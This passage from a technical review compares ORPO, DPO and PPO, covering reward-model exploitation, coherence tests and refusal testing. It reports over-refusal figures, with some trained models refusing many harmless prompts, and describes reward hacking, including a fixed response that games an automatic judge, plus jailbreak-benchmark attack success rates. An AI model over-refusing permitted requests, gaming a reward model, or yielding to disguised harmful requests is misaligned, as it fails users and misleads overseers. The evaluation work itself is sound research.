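| 4 (mistaken) | 70.8% | 31.0% |

Training with an accurate reward model nearly eliminates the bad answer, but if the reward model's scores are wrong, training makes that answer the usual reply. Raising the penalty β limits the damage from wrong scores but also weakens the correction from accurate ones. Liu and colleagues note that tuning this penalty can materially change how the final model behaves.

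Raheja and Pochhi describe how such exploitation typically unfolds. As the model moves away from the reference, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers rises at first and then falls. Zheng and colleagues' fixed response won most AlpacaEval comparisons while ignoring the question, which shows how far a deliberate search can inflate an automatic score.

PPO also needs more memory and computation than ORPO. It typically uses four models: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will score. If each has seven billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes, against 14 for ORPO. The model in training must also generate new answers throughout training, one token at a time. A smaller reward model reduces the memory and computation needed but is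 more likely to score answers wrongly. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT.

### Using a reward model without PPO

A developer can use a reward model without PPO. In iterative DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or another judge ranks them, DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. ORPO could also train on pairs made this way. The sick-day answer would then have a good chance of being one of the rejected answers, which it was not in the fixed dataset.

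One round of training on pairs built from a model's own answers and ranked by a reward model has helped DPO much more than ORPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, with ArmoRM as the reward model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 13.5% to 25.1% with DPO but only to 17.3% with ORPO. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 19.2% to 28.9% with DPO and to 21.7% with ORPO. Meng and colleagues found a similar gap with the same starting model, although ORPO came much closer to DPO on Mistral-Instruct.

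ORPO's SFT term may explain the difference. When the chosen answer comes from the model itself, imitating it teaches the model to write what it already writes fairly often. The useful information is mostly in the contrast between the two answers, to which ORPO often gives little weight. However, these runs all started from chat models and used pairs that each model generated before training, so they don't show what repeated rounds of ORPO from a base model would achieve.

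### When DPO and RLHF reach the same model

DPO's loss is derived from the RLHF objective, so with perfect data and optimization the two methods should produce the same model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when one of the networks is too limited to represent what it should learn. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and measures quality by the true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

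| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either may be better |

In the top right cell, RLHF relies on a faulty reward model, while DPO doesn't use one. A small reward model paired with a large language model, as in InstructGPT, might fall in this cell. In the bottom left cell, RLHF can learn the right reward and then find the best language model within its limits. DPO instead finds the model that best fits the comparisons, which may not give the best answers. Shi and colleagues prove that even online DPO, with pairs drawn from the current model by a carefully designed sampler, cannot always close this gap. When both networks are limited in matching ways, RLHF and DPO perform equally well,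 and online DPO can outperform both.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that when a language model is too limited to represent the true reward, DPO can reverse a preference or leave the average reward lower than before training. DPO then finds the closest reward the model can represent, and comparisons with more pairs count more. Suppose a model has a single setting for answer length, and people like advice to be long and factual answers to be short. If most of the pairs concern advice, DPO will lengthen every answer, even if most users ask for facts.

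RLHF can't lower the average reward if its reward model is accurate. Its objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The unchanged reference model incurs no penalty, so any model that beats it on this objective must have at least as high an average reward. This guarantee doesn't hold if the reward model is inaccurate, for example if it overrates sick days.

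A separate reward model may also need fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues consider a reward that depends on only k of an answer's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while the error of a reward model restricted to a few features can shrink at about k log(d)/n. Mistral 7B represents an answer with 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. If 20 of them mattered, the two rates would be 0.067 and 0.0027 with UltraFeedback's 61,000 comparisons, a 25-fold difference ignoring constant factors.

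That advantage depends on an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is hard to do at scale. For a more practical estimator that only penalizes large weights, the bound is the square root of k log(d)/n, or 0.052 here. Again ignoring constants, this bound would guarantee no advantage over DPO beyond about 100,000 pairs. Developers normally train reward models with neither restriction, so the theorem shows a possible gain that the usual reward model may not achieve. Liu and colleagues favor an explicit reward model when data efficiency or robustness matters most, and DPO when the language model can adequately capture the preferences.

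### The 2026 result on the reference model

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF can diverge for another reason, a poor reference model. They define a gap for each pair, which is the log probability of the whole chosen answer minus that of the whole rejected one. At the RLHF optimum,

gap = gap in the reference model + (reward difference)/β

A warm answer of 100 tokens might have an average log probability of −0.8 per token, and a blunt answer of 40 tokens an average of −1.0. Their total log probabilities are then −80 and −40, so the warm answer's total is lower by 40. If the warm answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal model under RLHF's objective narrows that gap by 10, to 30. That model is still far more likely to write the blunt answer word for word than the warm one.

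According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the gap at the RLHF optimum is positive for every pair. In their Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment, 45.5% of the pairs violated this condition. When the condition fails, DPO can lower its loss while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. In the example, raising the gap from −40 to −30 cuts the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the blunt answer remains more probable.

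The "if and only if" is doubtful because the two halves of the proof treat the labels differently. One half allows labelers to disagree. With a reward difference of 1, 73% of them choose the warm answer, and DPO's average loss is lowest when the gap has risen by exactly 10. That is also the RLHF optimum, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails. The other half assumes that labelers always choose the warm answer. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the gap grows without limit, so the methods disagree even when the condition holds. The disagreement therefore comes from treating a single label as certain and doesn't depend on the reference model. Yang and colleagues themselves say in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether the gap is positive or negative.

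Longer texts have lower total probabilities, so the gap depends heavily on which answer is longer. The gap's standard deviation was 46.7, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. Most of the violations behind the 45.5% figure are probably pairs in which the reference model gave the chosen text a lower probability, which length alone could cause. They aren't evidence that the model would write a bad answer in nearly half of all conversations.

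Their experiments do show that a bad starting point hurts. They first fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs with the damaged model as the reference. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. A variant of DPO that requires a larger improvement on each pair, especially pairs to which the reference assigns low probability, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. DPO's win rate didn't fall steadily as corruption increased, and the runs with more corruption also had less clean data for DPO. Still, the variant's lead of at least eight points suggests that a developer can repair part of the damage by changing the loss.

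### Which arguments apply to ORPO

The dispute over equivalence mostly doesn't apply to ORPO, which was not derived from the RLHF objective. ORPO has no reference model, so it can't inherit one's mistakes, and it compares average log probabilities. In the example, it already treats −0.8 and −1.0 as correctly ordered, even though the answers differ in length. Yang and colleagues make this point about SimPO, which avoids the problem but can no longer be said to share RLHF's optimum.

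ORPO's optimum can be quite different from RLHF's. Suppose a model can give only a warm or a blunt answer, each a single token, and 73% of labelers prefer the warm one. The SFT term is lowest when the model gives the warm answer 73% of the time, matching the labels. ORPO's penalty is lowest at 62%, so the full loss is lowest somewhere between the two. RLHF, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, would give the warm answer more than 99.99% of the time, because it uses the labels to estimate which answer is better and then strongly favors that answer. This toy case exaggerates the contrast, since a real dataset usually has one label per pair. But when labelers disagree over similar prompts, ORPO tends to reproduce their disagreement.

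The argument about limited language models probably applies to ORPO too, because ORPO also fits the language model directly to the pairs and weights each comparison by how often it appears. ORPO isn't guaranteed to keep average reward at or above that of its starting model, but this matters less than it does for DPO after SFT because a base model is such a poor assistant. The theorem on data efficiency concerns DPO, so it only suggests what might hold for ORPO. ORPO shares only part of DPO's advantage over a faulty reward model. It avoids the faulty model, but its loss doesn't lead to the RLHF optimum even with perfect data.

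ORPO is also vulnerable to a faulty judge. If GPT-4 had rated the sick-day answer higher in UltraFeedback, ORPO would train the model to imitate that answer. PPO adds a further risk because it reinforces any answer that the reward model overrates, including answers nobody has seen before. With ORPO, the model can pick up only the mistakes in its data and others it generalizes from them.

### PPO against DPO in practice

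*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) reports that in early comparisons DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment control and summarization, and was much simpler. Raheja and Pochhi cite later work in which PPO did better when the preference data lacked diversity, as the coverage argument predicts. These findings are compatible because a narrow task like summarization needs fewer kinds of answers in the data than a general assistant does.

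The only direct comparison of ORPO with PPO used small OPT models, and it is weak evidence of how ORPO would do against a well-tuned PPO run with a strong reward model. DPO is an imperfect stand-in for ORPO in the other comparisons, because single-stage ORPO scored well below DPO when both were trained on the same preference pairs.

### What developers choose

Published recipes mostly keep the stages separate. Liu and colleagues list InstructGPT and Llama 2 among the systems that used PPO. Tülu 3 followed the three-stage order that Lambert describes as current practice, with DPO as its preference stage. Srivastava and Aggarwal still call RLHF the dominant approach to alignment, and attribute large gains in step-by-step reasoning to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

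In April 2024, Hugging Face, the data company Argilla and KAIST released a 141-billion-parameter Zephyr model, trained with ORPO from Mixtral 8x22B on about 7,000 preference pairs. This shows that ORPO can run at that size, but they did not release a two-stage model trained on the same pairs for comparison.

These choices are weak evidence about which method gives better answers. A laboratory that wants reinforcement learning for mathematics and code has to build systems for generating and scoring answers anyway, so it has less reason to avoid PPO. Developers also tend to reuse a pipeline that worked for their last model, whether or not they have tested the alternatives.

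## Testing whether the answers hold together

Studies of ORPO mostly report win rates, which combine everything a judge likes about an answer and don't show separately whether the text is fluent, on topic and consistent. An experiment with SimPO shows that a model can get worse in these respects and still score well.

### A repetitive model with good scores

When Meng and colleagues replaced SimPO's average log probability with a sum, the resulting models wrote long, repetitive text. The table lists benchmark scores for one of these models and for other models in the same Mistral-Base setting.

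| Model | MT-Bench, GPT-4 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| ORPO | 7.3 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| DPO | 7.3 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| SimPO | 7.3 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 16.6 |
| SimPO with sums (repetitive) | 7.3 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 9.4 |

A reader could not tell from the repetitive model's scores that its text repeated itself. GPT-4 gave it the same grade as SimPO, DPO and ORPO. Its raw win rate was higher than DPO's or ORPO's, and it beat ORPO on Arena-Hard. It scored below both DPO and ORPO only on GPT-4 Turbo's grades and the length-controlled win rate, and it still scored above the SFT model on those.

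Summing log probabilities puts long answers at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, the warm answer has 100 tokens, and its total is 40 lower than the shorter, blunt answer's. To match it, the warm answer's average has to rise from −0.8 to −0.4, which means raising the probability of a typical token from 45% to 67%. The model therefore learns to make long text very predictable, as repeated phrases are. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log probability was 0.82 with sums, 0.59 with DPO and 0.34 with averages.

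ORPO also uses averages, so it should avoid this fault. Its SFT term alone might not be enough to prevent it: contrastive preference optimization (CPO) also has an SFT term but uses sums, and its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

ORPO might still produce broken text for another reason, which is that training can make the chosen answers less probable. This happened when Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin, and the output first improved and then got worse. It also happened in Mistral 7B with a λ of 1, so the output of ORPO models with a large λ needs checking for broken text. The ORPO paper reports no such check.

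### Five tests on one pair of answers

Suppose the panicking speaker writes, "I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One model answers: "Panicking before a presentation is normal, and you are not alone. Go to bed early tonight, because sleep matters most. Choose the two points that matter most. Keep practicing until dawn, so that every word is perfect. You are not alone, and you will do well."

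Another model answers: "Practice the slides twice this evening. Choose the two points that matter most. Then go to bed early."

The first answer contradicts itself by recommending both going to bed early and practicing until dawn. A judge in a hurry might well prefer it anyway, because it is kinder and more than twice as long. The table gives hand-assigned scores for both answers on simple versions of five tests.

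| Test | Longer answer (preferred) | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of words and word pairs (1 means no repeats) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Grammatical sentences | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompt's content words that reappear | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Contradictory pairs of sentences | 1 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Consistent with a later reply of "go to bed at ten" | no | yes |

**Repetition and broken text.** The first row uses a formula from *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026). It divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) by the total number of n-grams, then averages the result over several values of n. The longer answer has 37 distinct words out of 46 (0.80) and 41 distinct word pairs out of 45 (0.91), for an average of 0.86.

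This answer loses points mainly for repeating "you are not alone", which is harmless. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Calculating it over a sliding window of fixed length reduces that problem. A string of random words would get a nearly perfect score, so the test shouldn't be used alone. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a compression ratio, which also detects repetition but would still score random words well.

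*Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages* detects text in the wrong language by measuring the share of words missing from a dictionary of the intended language. This also catches gibberish, but it can penalize names and new words, and it misses nonsense made of real words.

**Grammar.** *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) scores each text from 0 to 1 using a classifier trained on acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and counts a score of 0.95 or more as fluent. Both example answers should pass, since a contradiction can be grammatical.

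Another common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. *ContextBench* (2025) compared cross-entropy, a closely related measure, with five people's ratings of 80 short texts and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between predictability and fluency. Those texts ranged from completely unnatural to perfectly fluent, so the result may not hold among answers that are all fairly fluent. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the perplexity of a model's nursing notes by more than 15% and interprets this as better readability and coherence, but more conventional wording would also lower perplexity.

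An LLM judge can also rate fluency separately from content. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore facts and relevance and rate only the language, from 0 (word salad) to 4 (flawless). This makes the rating less likely to reflect a preference for the advice, though a judge may not fully follow the instruction.

**Staying on topic.** The table counts how many of the words "presentation", "tomorrow" and "panicking" reappear in the answer. The shorter answer is entirely relevant but scores zero because it mentions slides instead. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, handle such synonyms better. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings.

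Both methods give higher scores to answers that echo the question. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model called BabyLlama. Asked what it liked to do in summer, the model repeated the question, then said that winter was about to begin and that the months were "hotter and colder". An overlap test would rate this answer as very relevant.

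**Self-contradiction.** A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A tester can run it on every pair of sentences in an answer. Comparing only neighboring sentences would miss the contradiction in the example, because the advice about choosing two points comes in between.

Averaging the contradiction probability over all sentence pairs would dilute a single contradiction, so the highest probability is more informative. But longer answers have more pairs and so more false alarms. An answer of 40 sentences has 780 pairs, and a model that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce about eight false alarms. Conditional advice, such as resting if tired and practicing if not, could easily cause one. The test also misses contradictions that appear only when three or more sentences are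 taken together.

**Consistency across turns.** The tester asks a follow-up question that the first answer should already have settled, such as when to go to bed. The longer answer advises both practicing until dawn and going to bed early, so replying "at ten" or "at dawn" would contradict part of it. Each model has to continue from its own first answer, since a shared conversation would test whether its reply is consistent with an answer it didn't write. This test penalizes a model that corrects an earlier mistake and rewards one that sticks to it, so someone has to read the failures.

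People can rate these qualities too, if their instructions define each one separately. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defines coherence as keeping a consistent thread throughout, and fluency as grammatical English. It also tells raters not to mark down simple English. With these definitions, a careful rater could prefer the longer answer, rate it as fluent and still score it low for coherence.

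### How similar a model's answers are

Hong and colleagues didn't measure coherence, but they did measure how similar a model's answers were to one another. They sampled five answers at temperature 1 (the model's unmodified probabilities) to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts and compared their embeddings. The table gives average cosine similarities. (The paper's printed formula could never exceed 0.25, so the published values must be plain averages.)

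| Model | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8012 | 0.6019 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.8909 | 0.5173 |
| Llama-2 7B, SFT then DPO | 0.8889 | 0.5658 |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 0.9008 | 0.5091 |

The ORPO models gave more similar answers to the same prompt and less similar answers to different prompts. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to the instruction. That would help the models stay on topic, but make them less useful to someone who wants several different ideas for opening a talk.

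The DPO models are a poor basis for comparison, however, because DPO barely improved Phi-2 and failed on Llama-2. Broken answers may vary at random for a single prompt yet share the same faults across prompts, which would produce the same pattern even if ORPO had no special effect on diversity. High similarity also doesn't show that answers are coherent, since a model that always gave the same nonsensical answer would score 1 in both columns.

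In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite for answers to the same prompt. They trained LLaMA 7B with several methods, all starting from the same SFT model. A larger Llama model then judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer in factuality (which here includes completeness) and in conciseness. They measured diversity by comparing the embeddings of 16 answers to each prompt.

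Each cell in the table has three results, one each for 1,033 prompts similar to the training data, the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and 533 prompts that ask for several steps in sequence. All results use sampling at temperature 1.

| Method | Factuality (%) | Conciseness (%) | Diversity (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 / 60.5 / 75.8 | 61.2 / 48.7 / 58.0 | 0.258 / 0.288 / 0.211 |
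| ORPO | 77.6 / 62.1 / 81.1 | 61.9 / 44.1 / 52.9 | 0.260 / 0.308 / 0.212 |
| DPO | 76.5 / 66.2 / 85.0 | 43.1 / 25.6 / 29.6 | 0.246 / 0.261 / 0.188 |
| PPO | 77.6 / 58.9 / 75.4 | 62.1 / 56.1 / 55.0 | 0.264 / 0.302 / 0.209 |

ORPO's answers were more varied than DPO's on all three sets, and at least as varied as the SFT model's. This contradicts the ORPO paper, but Janiak and colleagues had a working DPO model, used a different embedding model and gave ORPO a separate SFT stage first, any of which might explain the difference. Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that ORPO makes a model's answers more alike.

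ORPO also stayed fairly close to the SFT model in factuality and conciseness, with gaps of 0.7 to 5.3 points. The standard error of each difference is about 2 to 3 points if the two models' scores are treated as independent. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term keeps it close to the original model in conciseness. DPO's conciseness was 18 to 28 points lower than the SFT model's because it tended to write long answers. Those long answers may have raised its factuality score, which rewards completeness.

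None of these three measures would reliably detect the bedtime contradiction. A brief answer can be accurate in each sentence and still contradict itself, and varied answers can all be incoherent. The judge's instructions included a criterion called "linguistic correctness", which would have been closer to a fluency rating, but it refers to Polish grammar although the test sets are in English, and the paper reports no results for it.

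### Ratings in particular fields

There appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 in which people or judges rated the coherence of stories by ORPO-trained models. An older study, *CS4* (2024), shows how one could be run. It measured the coherence of 3,000 stories that six models wrote in response to 500 prompts. Three of the models were versions of OLMo 7B: the base model, the SFT model and one with preference training. The study found a trade-off between following the prompt's instructions and telling a coherent story. A comparison of ORPO with DPO should therefore measure both, because a model might gain coherence by ignoring difficult instructions.

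Automatic judges may be good enough for that comparison. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method of scoring stories and found that it picked the better story in 94% of pairs written by language models. When one story was by a person and the other by a model, it was right only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The method could help rank two models' stories, but it couldn't show that either model writes as well as people do.

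The nearest evidence for summaries is a set of win rates from *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then used GPT-5-nano to compare its summaries of Reddit posts and news articles with reference summaries. ORPO straight from the base model won 64.2% of comparisons on Reddit and 47.6% on news. After SFT on Reddit, ORPO won 61.0% on Reddit and 35.3% on news.

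This result favors the single stage, at least with the full ORPO loss. The extra SFT may have tied the model more closely to the style of Reddit summaries. But the judge picked whichever summary was better overall, so the result doesn't show whether the single-stage summaries were more coherent. The judge was also imperfect. On a separate question-answering task, it agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (69% to 77%).

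ORPO's best result on news, 82.4%, came from training on news summaries written by a larger model. Karouzos and colleagues found that this kind of training also caused mode collapse, in which a model's outputs become much less varied. They measured variety in wording, meaning and logic across 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. Their logical measure counts contradictions between summaries as diversity, so a high score could mean that the model gives conflicting accounts of the same article.

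There seem to be no coherence ratings for ORPO on medical or legal text either. The nursing-note study used DPO, and its perplexity results can't replace a clinician's check of whether a note gives contradictory doses.

In the most relevant dialogue study, Salhan and colleagues compared ORPO with CPO on a very small model trained on 100 million words. The model continued a conversation, and a larger model rewrote its reply to be more coherent and less repetitive. They used the rewritten reply as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. People rated the results on six qualities: grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. Training made the replies more grammatical and cohesive, but the model still had difficulty holding a meaningful conversation.

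Those preference pairs targeted coherence directly, unlike UltraFeedback's general ratings. The study therefore suggests that preference training can improve coherence when the data favors coherent answers. It provides much less evidence about ORPO models trained on ordinary preference pairs, or about models with billions of parameters.

*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) is closer to the example of the panicking speaker. It trained models to choose suitable strategies in supportive conversations, using ORPO, SimPO and three other preference methods. All of them worked, and some did better than DPO. These results cover the models' use of support strategies, not whether their advice is consistent from one turn to the next.

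The clearest result on broken text concerns models that slip into the wrong language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested two small open models, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, on 1,000 prompts with three answers each, and measured how often whole lines and individual words were in the right language. At a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, the OLMo2 base model's average score for lines fell to 0.30. With ORPO, both models' scores stayed nearly perfect.

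ORPO did about as well as SFT or slightly better, and much better than DPO. The near tie with SFT suggests that most of the improvement comes from imitation and that the penalty on rejected answers adds little. All three methods were trained under identical conditions in the study, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage because it needs a lower learning rate.

Staying in one language is only a small part of fluency. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) trained a separate model to score the fluency of Norwegian text, and its scores for three models agreed with a manual evaluation. A model trained with on-policy reinforcement learning was the most fluent, followed by one trained with SFT on translated data and then Mistral Nemo. None of the three used ORPO, but the same scorer could compare the fluency of an ORPO model and a two-stage one separately from general preference.

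## Testing whether the model refuses what it should

A safety test has to measure both how often the model answers harmful prompts (the attack success rate) and how often it refuses harmless ones (the over-refusal rate), because training can easily lower one rate by raising the other. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives an example with DPO. Training cut the model's unsafe answers from 4.0% to 3.0% on one set of prompts and from 14.1% to 5.8% on another, but raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from 8.2% to 19.3%. With a different way of selecting the preference pairs, the model gave no unsafe answers, which would make it the best version by attack success rate alone, but it refused up to 48.2% of the harmless prompts.

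### The tests and their judges

Four collections of prompts appear often in research on refusals. The table gives the number of prompts used in the two main ORPO studies described below.

| Test | Prompts | What the model should do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | harmful questions | refuse or answer safely | 700 |
| StrongREJECT | harmful requests, made directly and in six disguised forms | refuse | 420 |
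| WildJailbreak | harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal | refuse | 2,000 |
| XSTest | harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | answer | 250 |

XSTest includes a harmless question about where to buy a can of Coke, which a model that reacts to single words might mistake for a question about cocaine. Such prompts are more informative than ordinary harmless ones, which almost every model answers. BeaverTails is also the name of a training dataset, so a model trained on it needs a test from another source.

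Harmful answers and over-refusals need different judges. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to decide whether answers to harmful prompts were harmful. To measure over-refusal, it searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It also tried Llama Guard on over-refusal, which gave a rate of 0.8% for one ORPO model, compared with 31.6% from the phrase search. A refusal to say where to buy a Coke is safe, so a classifier that looks for harm will miss it. The phrase search can also miss refusals if they are worded unusually.

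Some answers are neither refusals nor harmful, because they make no sense or ignore the question. A classifier like Llama Guard would probably label most of them safe, whereas some studies count them as successful attacks. A model that produced only gibberish could therefore have an attack success rate close to 0% in one study and 100% in another.

Averages can also hide a weak spot. One ORPO model in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had an attack success rate of 3.8% on StrongREJECT (16 of 420 prompts), but 11 of the 16 successful attacks came from one of the seven forms. Results can also vary between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran another of their ORPO models twice with the same settings, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and answered them in the other.

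### Which answer the pairs reward

For harmful prompts in the training pairs to teach a model to refuse, the labels must favor refusals, and ordinary preference labels may not. If labelers compare two answers to the coffee request purely on helpfulness, they may well prefer a clear list of sedatives to a polite refusal. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training for helpfulness and safety together, corrects for this with separate safety labels. It swaps the two answers if the chosen one is harmful and the rejected one is safe, and drops the pair if both are harmful.

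They did not test ORPO, but dropping those pairs probably matters more for ORPO than for DPO. When both answers are harmful, DPO only trains the model to rank one above the other. ORPO's SFT term also trains the model to write the chosen harmful answer, and when λ is small, that is most of what the model learns from the pair.

The source of the refusals matters too. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), DPO with refusals written by people raised the refusal rate too far and made the model forget earlier skills. The report attributes this to their wording, to which the SFT model assigned very low probability. DPO with refusals that the SFT model generated when instructed to refuse had neither side effect.

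A developer who trains in a single stage can't easily use this remedy, because a base model doesn't reliably refuse when told to. The refusals have to come from people or from another model. It isn't known whether such refusals cause the same trouble under ORPO. ORPO trains the model directly to imitate the chosen answers, so the model might adapt to unfamiliar wording more smoothly than under DPO, or it might use the same wording in response to harmless prompts.

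### ORPO after SFT

Janiak and colleagues compared factuality and diversity using LLaMA 7B models, which they also trained to refuse. Every method started from an SFT model that had learned only from ordinary instructions. The researchers then trained it on about 9,700 ordinary examples and 10,800 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

The tests used 2,465 harmful prompts from the same dataset and two unfamiliar sets, BeaverTails and 1,000 prompts from DataAdvisor. The same Llama judge compared each answer with a safe reference answer. Human annotators agreed with its safety verdicts 98.4% of the time, so errors by the judge can't explain large differences between methods.

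The table gives attack success rates in percent at temperature 1. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, rather than on pairs of answers. In the best-of-16 row, the SFT model generated 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model used for PPO selected one.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
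| SFT, best of 16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

On familiar prompts, ORPO was seven points worse than DPO. On DataAdvisor, it gave harmful answers to nearly half of the prompts, while DPO and PPO almost never did. KTO's lead over ORPO was smaller, but on both unfamiliar sets it was about five times the standard error of the difference. Low-temperature sampling barely helped ORPO, which still failed on 39.0% of BeaverTails prompts and 50.1% of DataAdvisor prompts.

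ORPO halved the SFT model's attack success rate on DataAdvisor, but the SFT model never saw the safety pairs, so this compares a model with safety training to one without any. The study did not include an SFT run on the safe answers alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from ORPO's penalty on the unsafe ones.

ORPO's lack of a reward model can't be the main reason for its weakness here, because DPO did about as well as PPO with a fixed dataset and no reward model. Best-of-16 sampling did use a reward model, to pick one of the SFT model's 16 answers to each DataAdvisor prompt, but the picks were harmful for 73.9% of the prompts. If the 16 answers were independent, at least one would be safe for 77% of the prompts. Either the answers to a given prompt tended to be harmful together, or the reward model often failed to pick a safe one. With the same reward model, PPO's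 answers were harmful for only 2.0% of the prompts, so training on the model's own answers evidently extended refusals to prompts that the SFT model almost always answered.

Janiak and colleagues instead suspect the SFT term in ORPO's loss. That would fit the gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Training a model to copy safe answers teaches it how to respond to those prompts and similar ones, whereas training it on the contrast between safe and unsafe answers may teach it something more general about what to avoid.

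The study tested over-refusal on ordinary instructions, including those from AlpacaEval, that had nothing suspicious about them. ORPO wrongly refused between 0.4% and 1.7% of these harmless prompts, DPO between 0.4% and 2.2%, and PPO up to 5.2%. DPO's low attack success rate might still have come with many refusals of harmless questions that sound suspicious, like the one about Coke, and this test would not have detected them.

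### ORPO from a base model

Nguyen and colleagues trained ORPO without a separate SFT stage and tested for both errors on difficult prompts. They compared it with SFT and with a variant in which the training answers begin with reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The table gives percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for over-refusal in parentheses.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
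|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 (3.2–8.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 (54.0–65.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 (36.8–48.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 (28.8–40.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 (0.0–1.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 (30.4–41.6) |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 (0.0–2.0) |
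| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 (25.2–37.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 (12.8–22.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 (56.8–68.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 (18.4–29.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 (26.8–37.6) |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, and on WildJailbreak its rate was 16 to 41 points lower than SFT's. It also refused fewer harmless prompts than SFT did. That difference was large for Llama and Qwen but within the margin of error for Gemma.

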